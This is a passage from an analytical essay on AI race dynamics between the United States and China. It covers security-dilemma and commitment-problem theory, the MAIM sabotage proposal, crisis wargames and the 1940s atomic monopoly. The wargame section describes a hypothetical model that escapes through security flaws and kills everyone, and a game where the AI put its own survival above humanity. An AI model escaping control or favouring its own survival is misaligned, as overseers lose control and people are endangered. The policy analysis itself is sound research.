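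The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out when the problem is worst in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He used two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning roughly whether it is easier to take territory and destroy forces than to protect them. When attack is easier, striking first pays, and a state can't ignore even a small increase in its neighbour's forces. The other is whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A fixed fortress threatens nobody, so a peaceful state can build one without alarming its neighbours. Tanks can hold a border or cross it. Together, the variables give four situations:

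| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell attack from defence | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm against each other and have reason to strike first | Arming still alarms others, but a state can protect itself without matching everything its rival buys |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression still pays; a rival's choice of weapons gives warning | Safest: peaceful states can defend themselves without frightening anyone |

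Experts disagree about where AI belongs in this table. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think attackers have the advantage in the areas that worry them most. AI could help design a pathogen much faster than anyone could develop a cure, and the owners of power grids and water systems often leave software flaws unfixed for years.

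Rivals may struggle to tell attack from defence, because a large data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a system meant to dominate the world. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), think AI is close to the worst case for this problem. Its military and civilian uses are often identical and run through the whole economy, so an inspector who could check a limit on AI would also see military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about superintelligence. They expect a project to build it to need the very largest data centres, which rivals could spot, though they concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites. But a rival mostly needs to know what people are doing inside a data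 centre, and a satellite can only show how big it is.

If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about attack, and Vaynman and Volpe about secrecy, AI belongs in the most dangerous cell. Rivals also can't easily tell whether the leader is being careful. From outside, a laboratory that has paused for safety tests looks much like one that is hiding its best model, so a leader that does what the third step requires may still frighten its rivals.

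### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up their forces against each other unusually fast, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Military AI took up only a small share of defence budgets, and Scharre thought AI was a general-purpose technology, like electricity. He still saw serious dangers, but thought they came from a security dilemma, in which each military that automates to react faster pushes the others to do the same, until people can no longer keep up with the fighting. Calling the competition a race can also do harm, because militaries that believe they are in one may skip tests.

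Scharre was writing about armed forces, but much of the competition now falls outside defence budgets. Hendrycks and his co-authors count several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" under way. It is still useful to distinguish a state in a pure security dilemma, which would stop if it could be sure that its rival would stop too, from one that wants to dominate and would continue anyway.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is publicly talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. The lack of public signs is limited evidence, since a government with a secret crash programme would also say little. The three also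 point out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry, which gains from competitive policies, and that China may start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

The title refers to three risks of such a race: a rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI, in which case neither state wins. The first is a direct problem for advocates of primacy, because at most one country can win and it may not be the United States.

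Rendall and colleagues see several routes to war. A weaker nuclear state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, much as the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as "dead hand". States can count missiles and planes, but nobody has a good way to measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. Each may also fear that the balance is about to shift against it.

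### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

The last of these fears can cause a war even when nobody has misjudged anything. Since war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain, because it will later have the power and the motive to break it.

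Suppose, for example, that two states dispute something worth 1 point a year for the next 20 years. The winner of a war would keep it for the whole period, and each side would lose 2 points by fighting. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning this year, but only a 20% chance from next year onwards.

- If they fight now, the declining state expects 0.6 × 20 − 2 = 10 points, and the rising state expects 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6.
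- If they split the prize 60–40 for all 20 years, they get 12 and 8, so both prefer the split to war.
- Next year, though, the rising state could fight for the remaining 19 years and expect 0.8 × 19 − 2 = 13.2. Keeping to the split would give it only 0.4 × 19 = 7.6.

The rising state will therefore demand new terms. It won't accept less than 13.2, which leaves at most 19 − 13.2 = 5.8 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this year, the declining state can count on no more than 6.8 by waiting. It expects 10 from war, so it attacks.

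If the dispute lasted only five years, war would be worth 1 point and waiting could be worth as much as 3.8, so a concession might keep the peace. With these numbers, concessions can no longer keep the peace once the dispute lasts more than 12 years. This is a problem for Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991", because a rival that expects to be behind for longer has more reason to act early. Aschenbrenner's deal also has the commitment problem, because the United States would offer it only after the balance had shifted.

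A much more destructive war would change the result. If fighting itself took more than 11 points from each side, the declining state would accept this year's concession and keep the peace, even if it expected to get nothing afterwards. Nuclear weapons have this effect in most disputes. But a state that thinks it is about to lose its independence may value that above anything else being negotiated, and accept a very high risk to keep it.

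### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman use this fear to argue against racing to superintelligence. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. They conclude that if both assumptions are true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence would let the United States defeat any rival, including nuclear powers, then China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would have reason to attack it before it finished, perhaps in a limited way that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger, each with a problem. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The project might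 stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no spare time for safety. Spying could also let a rival keep up by stealing results, and a rival whose spying failed would have more reason to attack.

A state that gets past its rivals would face two more dangers. First, only extremely fast progress could give it an advantage over every other military and AI system, and AI is hardest to control when progress is fast. Second, whoever controlled an AI system able to defeat every foreign army could probably overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so winning the race might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

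They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect.

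That conclusion depends heavily on valuing a lone win at 2, much less than mutual restraint. If a lone win were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did, and the two would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The two assumptions don't determine this value. They imply that losing control would be terrible and perhaps more likely than otherwise, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is.

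In one of the paper's own examples, a state races on exactly these assumptions. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it were convinced that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%. The assumptions alone give it no reason to believe that, though inspections might.

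So calling racing self-defeating goes too far, but a narrower version of the argument holds and seriously weakens the strong version of primacy. Anyone who believes a lead in AI will be decisive should expect rivals to believe it too, and can't plan as if those rivals would do nothing until the leader had won.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's theory explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AI would cause the decline. In a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and it has continued its nuclear programme despite the enormous American advantage. Fearon does not see why economic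 growth from AI would make more difference than the advantage the United States already has.

Fearon thinks a nuclear state can counter the missile defences, sabotage and submarine-hunting that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, move weapons by a random draw that no machine could predict, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. The attacker also has to turn brilliant designs into factories and trained units, which takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree, and it could never rehearse the attack on a real enemy.

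Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. At 99.9% it rises to 74%, which leaves about a one in four chance that at least one warhead survives. The odds would be very different if the attacks were not independent, for example if the attacker found a single way to disable the whole command system. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires something of that kind.

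Fearon thinks it is hard to say anything useful about a machine far beyond human understanding, so he looks for things that even such a machine couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, just as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty. But a state planning to disarm a nuclear power needs to be confident that the attack will work, and the mere possibility that superintelligence will find a way doesn't justify that confidence.

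If Fearon is right, the second step of the primacy argument fails against nuclear-armed rivals such as China, the ones advocates most need to constrain. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A Chinese government ordered to close its AI laboratories would probably care a great deal, so the United States could be far ahead in AI and still have to back down.

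China would also have less reason to start a preventive war if its leaders understood that an American lead wouldn't threaten the country's survival. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack as easily as a well-founded one. American advocates who promise that superintelligence will neutralize nuclear weapons therefore add to the danger, even if they are wrong about the technology.

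### Threatening sabotage openly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act on this fear, and they want to make the threat of sabotage orderly. They reject what they call the monopoly strategy, in which the United States would gather its chips and researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence first. They believe that satellites would easily find the compound and that China would not wait quietly for the results. China's survival would depend on American goodwill even if the United States kept control of the superintelligence, and a loss of control would endanger everyone.

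Hendrycks and colleagues call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They think the leading powers are already in this position. Sabotage is triggered when any one rival judges that a project poses an unacceptable risk, either because it may succeed or because its developers may lose control. The clearest case is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation without people.

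States would respond in stages. They would start by spying, then secretly interfere with training so that a model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. Finally, they would threaten things unrelated to AI. The earlier stages are supposed to make the later ones unnecessary.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which no nuclear power can attack another without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM, states act before a project is finished rather than retaliating after an attack. This is closer to attacks on nuclear programmes, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is a poor guide to what would happen if someone attacked a Chinese or American data centre.

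Several measures are meant to stop a standoff like this from turning into a war:

- Rivals tell each other in advance what would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- They build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.
- They open their projects to inspection, so that rivals can leave ordinary AI services alone. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a project broke the rules.
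- They agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

AI fits Jervis's safer situations badly, as the last measure shows. A state that buried its computers to protect them would be acting purely defensively, but its rivals could take this as preparation for a bid to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think few states would try it, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

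### Why the threat might fail

Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published some of the main objections to threatening sabotage. As their critics quote them, they call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that states might attack too early because of poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter anybody, because a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or carries on and is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 100 and dominance would be worth 1,000. If losing the investment is the only penalty, the state should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 90%.

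Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies four difficulties in observing a rival's progress. First, states can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American equivalents. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Fourth, spies who can watch a state's progress can also steal its work, so the state will try to keep them out and may spread false information.

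A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes the stockpiling for a dash to superintelligence. False alarms could outnumber real ones. If one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of real bids and 90% of harmless projects, only about a third of their alarms will be genuine. Each side also has a reason to strike first, because it knows the other may panic.

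Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, also thinks the long period of uncertainty is the main danger, and concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners. A leader could in principle be more open without moving faster, though it would lose some of its lead.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics mainly by arguing that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence unstable, whether or not anyone had announced a policy of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and would do so more safely if they had first agreed on stages and inspections. They regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive. Hendrycks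 also edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published both Arnold's objection and this reply.

This is a good answer to people who blame MAIM for dangers it didn't create, but a weaker defence of the claim that MAIM deters. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection by saying that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky research methods. They still believe that in practice the full range of responses would deter such a state. But if a state loses only its project, the policy mostly delays it, and adding further punishment moves the policy closer to the war it is supposed to prevent.

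They also defend vague limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. But a state knows whether it has attacked a power grid, while nobody is likely to know exactly when AI has taken over research, because people hand over the work gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, with AI agents doing much of the programming. If a threat is tied to the end of that process, a state has little guidance about when to stop.

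The critic David Abecassis fears that the final stage could take only days or weeks, leaving too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits. Months or years would leave time to respond if the rival's agents found out at the start.

Rendall and his co-authors doubt that states would go as far as open war. Most leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy an AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's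 advanced chips and China claims it.

Spying and covert interference are much more plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them even when little is at stake. Such sabotage could erode a lead of a few months without starting a war, which would weaken the first and fourth steps of the primacy argument. The leader could also sabotage its rivals, and might do it better if its AI was better at hacking. So a leader confident in its defences may see the threat of sabotage as more useful against rivals than dangerous to itself, and MAIM restrains it only while it remains vulnerable.

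### Whether the leader can reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at two AI policy institutes, look for ways to make promises like the one in Aschenbrenner's deal believable. They address only the fear that the United States would use AI to threaten another country's survival. They don't think it's clear that AI could give anyone this power, but they want to reduce the risk that those who think it could will start a preventive war.

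They see two main obstacles. First, a penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and that no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and current ones may want more once they can get it. Evidence that today's government is peaceful therefore doesn't settle what a future government would do with far more power.

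The 20-year example shows which promises could work. The rising state gains 13.2 − 7.6 = 5.6 points by breaking the 60–40 deal, so it would keep its word if breaking the deal brought a penalty of 6. Giving up 6 points in advance to show good faith would not remove the incentive to break the deal, because the state would lose those points either way and would still gain 5.6 by breaking it. Patell and Guest find the same in their model. An aggressive state would accept a fixed loss to look peaceful until it was strong enough to attack, so only a penalty that depends on its later conduct can hold it to the promise.

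The measures available now are fairly weak on this test. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, open secret weapons programmes to more oversight, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Each would make breaking a promise more embarrassing or more difficult. But developers can rewrite a model's instructions, and American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Laws can also fail to cover the case that matters. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, and an AI attack might not meet those conditions.

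Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures well outside normal policy. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked, or systems that automatically shut down its own military data centres if it strikes first. But a dominant country might take its chips back by force, and both sides would have reason to learn how to fool the sensors these weapons and shutdown systems rely on.

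They admit that all this would probably not satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. A rival with doubts would need much less reassurance. Suppose the declining state in the 20-year example thinks there is only a one in five chance that power will shift at all. Keeping the 60–40 deal is then worth about 10.1 points to it, slightly more than war, even if it expects to get no more after a shift than it could win by fighting. In a case like that, modest reassurance could decide whether it fights.

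Reassurance suits the weak version of primacy, since a leader that wants only time for safety work loses little by giving up the ability to threaten others. It suits the strong version poorly because a leader that means to enforce AI limits inside China needs power that China can't resist. The leader would have to convince China that it would use that power to close a laboratory but never to bring down the government. Patell and Guest's measures protect a rival's survival but don't cover its laboratories, so they would not by themselves make those limits acceptable.

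## What players do in crisis games about an AI race

Theories of war explain when a trailing state would have a reason to attack, while crisis games show what people decide when they play governments and companies in a developing situation. A facilitator works out the consequences of their choices. Katzke and Futerman cite such games in their case against racing. The games are mainly relevant to the third and fourth steps of the primacy argument, that a leader uses its lead for safety and that rivals comply.

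### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the early versions. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents lessons from 43 later games, which three of its authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

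Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team can take two policy actions of any kind, and it divides its researchers among AI projects. It can keep its moves secret.

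Every team has a budget and scores for soft power, military power and cyber power. The facilitator uses these, often with dice, to decide what happens. Research advances through four levels, and AI at the top level would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own way of winning, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

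Most games had eight to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The players came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies and similar groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The facilitators ran 21 games in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China.

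Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequencies in words:

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| States raced through companies, by funding or backing them | Most games |
| States raced each other directly, usually after taking control of companies | A large minority |
| The trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing | "Quite a few" games |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
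| The sides agreed to slow down or build the AI jointly | A few games |
| At least one party broke such an agreement | Usually |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delayed deploying top-level AI because it might be unsafe | Never |

The last row is the most damaging to the third step. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait. Many of these players knew about the dangers of AI, and nearly every game had at least one team that championed safety. But the companies tended to urge others to pay for safety research while leaving their own until the end. In some games, players did pause before anybody reached the top level, and those games often ended better, but players were not willing to stop once they had a finished system.

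Defenders of primacy can fairly reply that these were close races, because more than one team often reached the top level on the final turn. Armstrong's model also predicts little care in close races. Each turn covered two years, so a team one year ahead would normally finish in the same turn as its rival. The games therefore don't test whether the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would make anyone more careful.

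### What the trailing side did

When a trailing government learned that a rival was about to finish, it had little time to catch up by research alone. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China and Tencent find out that Alphabet is pursuing top-level AI and launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the result. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Often one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a research lead built over the whole game could disappear in the last turn.

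A successful theft could also make the ending more dangerous, because two teams might then deploy. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, one deployment would carry a 30% risk of disaster, and two would carry a 51% risk.

A more careful leader might have avoided some attacks, because China was more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. But the facilitators also frequently saw strong safety efforts fail because a state that was behind started a conflict to keep its rival's values from becoming permanent. This is a problem even for the weak version of primacy.

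Superior cyber power occasionally let one side win outright before anyone had built top-level AI, which fits the second step. Military force helped those who used it much less. Seizing or blockading Taiwan's chip industry slowed American companies without stopping them. Fighting never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment.

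Negotiations that began near the end usually failed. The facilitators came to think that the two sides needed an agreement years earlier, with strong inspections and a guarantee that each could keep its own form of government. They don't know what would make the winner honour that guarantee, so such an agreement has the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's deal.

### A game in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) follows one game from start to finish. Gruetzemacher moderated the game, and its 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

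1. **2026.** The American team wants to hold China back, so it blocks all chip exports to China. The moderator says this makes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The game is about an hour old.
2. **The race towards 2027.** Breakthroughs bring human-level AI within reach. Each team distrusts the others and puts its resources into making AI more capable. No team spends anything on safety that turn, and the moderator warns that a catastrophe is now a matter of time unless they find a way to collaborate.
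3. **2027.** One team deploys a powerful model without being sure that it is safe. The model improves itself, finds security flaws that let it escape, and eventually kills everyone with a new kind of nanotechnology.

The American team began with the form of constraint that advocates of primacy usually prefer, but in the game this made Taiwan's factories more tempting to China. The team didn't use whatever time it gained to work on safety.

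In the Paris game, the players chose to block exports, neglect safety and deploy, while the moderator judged that the export ban would make an invasion more likely. The rules were based on the assumptions that powerful AI would come soon and that it would probably be dangerous. TIME points out that if those assumptions are wrong, the game's extrapolations have little to do with reality. The game therefore provides some evidence about how people behave in a race, but it isn't evidence that an unsafe model would kill everyone.

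Other games build in similar assumptions. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* run one in which AI advances at the speed they predicted. Steven Adler's *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, including an American president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that the AI would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

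Such a game can go badly even when the AIs aren't hostile. The host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast says in the episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that he took part in a similar exercise in which the United States and China went to war although the AIs were fairly benign. Unlike the Paris game, this one separates the danger of war from the danger of losing control, though it is only one game.

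### Advising an American president

RAND's exercises are shorter and leave less for players to invent. For about two hours, players act as the president's senior national security advisers, discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions in a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to around 13 people per session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

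The scenario closest to the primacy argument has two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has achieved AGI itself and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarised six runs of this scenario.

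The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about how valuable it was to be first. Those who thought it would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would need to bypass the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who prioritised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an "entente" with China, whereas Amodei uses the word for an alliance against China.

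This is useful evidence on the third step. The players all represented the same government and had the same briefing, but they disagreed about whether to use a lead to allow more time for safety. Some argued for going faster because they feared losing the lead. Before choosing, the players also wanted to know whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built what it claimed. A government that can't answer those questions doesn't know how long its lead is, or how much of it is available for safety work.

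The exercise provides almost no evidence about the fourth step. China appears in the script, but nobody plays it, so no Chinese team can refuse a demand, steal a model or accept an offer.

Players in four runs of another RAND exercise chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). This matters for any strategy based on threats, because a government that misjudges who attacked it can punish the wrong country.

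The 2026 exercises included more officials, but neither was about a race between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about biological risks with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

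Perhaps the most relevant exercise is secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials met in the White House Situation Room, where they tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race and played out each side's moves against the other's. He said the exercise was part of a planning process he started in 2022. Sullivan won't disclose how it ended.

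### How much weight the games can bear

Games are good at finding moves and reactions that a planner working alone would miss, because it is hard for one person to think through how several opponents will respond to each other. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried to predict what the parties to a conflict would do. Those who only imagined themselves in another person's position did badly, even if they were experts. When people took the roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones much more often.

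In the game Intelligence Rising, American elections often wrecked agreements, especially when a Republican replaced a Democrat and dropped the previous president's strategy. A Chinese government deciding whether to accept American promises would have to consider that risk. Officials also learn from games how unprepared they are. After a crisis simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies.

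Crisis games are much worse at showing how often real governments would do these things. In the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues advised players to be realistic but not too conservative. About one action in ten was supposed to be one that the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. A game with 30 actions would then include three such moves, and if they were independent, the chance of all three happening in reality would be one in a thousand. A story like that can still be worth studying, but not as a forecast.

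League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give further reasons for caution. Wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, players bring biases from their own backgrounds, and games push people to act more than real life does. Players who have come for an afternoon want to make a move, even when a real president could wait for another intelligence report.

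The choice of players matters most for conclusions about China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American government, and games that China won were often among the safer ones. These results conflict with Anthropic's warnings about Chinese laboratories, but they are weak evidence against those warnings because most of the people playing China were European or American. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that confident players may not be accurate. Even American players had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

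The game's creators also influenced the results at every stage. The three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, decided what happened when players tried something new, and helped write the paper. They designed the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory and from reports to clients. They left out games with a newer rule that gave players a set of policies for governing AI, although one of their findings was that government teams struggled to think of good policies. About half the games were paid work, and the game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks. The paper states most of these limitations.

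Players in crisis games don't suffer real losses, such as a destroyed city, a lost election or the death of a child. This probably makes attacks more common than they would be in reality, since a real leader would be far more afraid of nuclear retaliation. It may also make players too willing to deploy unsafe AI, because they don't have to live with the result. Both problems are worse on the last turn, when a team can break a promise without being hurt by it later.

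For these reasons, the finding that no team delayed deployment is a warning about what people do under pressure, not a measure of how often they do it. Researchers could test primacy more fairly by running the same game many times, giving the leader two months in some runs and two years in others, and comparing how much of the lead each group used for safety. None of these exercises did that.

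## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed an international system to control the technology, largely on its own terms, but failed to get one. This case is the closest test of the strong version of the primacy argument. The officials involved, unlike players in a crisis game, had just lived through a world war and had seen what the weapon did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

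In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reconstructed the attempt to put atomic weapons under international control, looking for lessons for AI governance. They warn that it is a single case, that one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

### From a shared authority to the Baruch Plan

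American officials discussed international control before they had a bomb. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and allowing international inspections. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a harder line. By late 1945 he had found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union, and he adopted Bush's plan for control in stages. In December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

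The most detailed American proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. A group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it for a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The consultants thought inspectors could not keep the world safe if states ran their own dangerous plants. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, but it would not stop its atomic work before the Authority existed.

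The report relied on openness and cooperation between the two powers rather than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. It also relied on denaturing, which meant adding another isotope to nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this was impractical.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but made four important changes:

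- **Punishment.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- **The veto.** The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could not use their vetoes to block that punishment.
- **Ownership.** Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium, and the Authority would own or manage only the dangerous activities.
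- **Order.** The process would begin with a survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once an adequate system of control was working. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since otherwise it might not recognise misuse. In principle, the United States was offering to transfer its primacy to an international body.

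The Soviet Union would have had to take that offer on trust. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. The plan asked the Soviets to reveal both first, and the United States would then decide whether to continue.

Much of the public argument was about the veto. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic". Wallace and others thought the quarrel was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told Americans that the clause was essential, which made it hard to drop.

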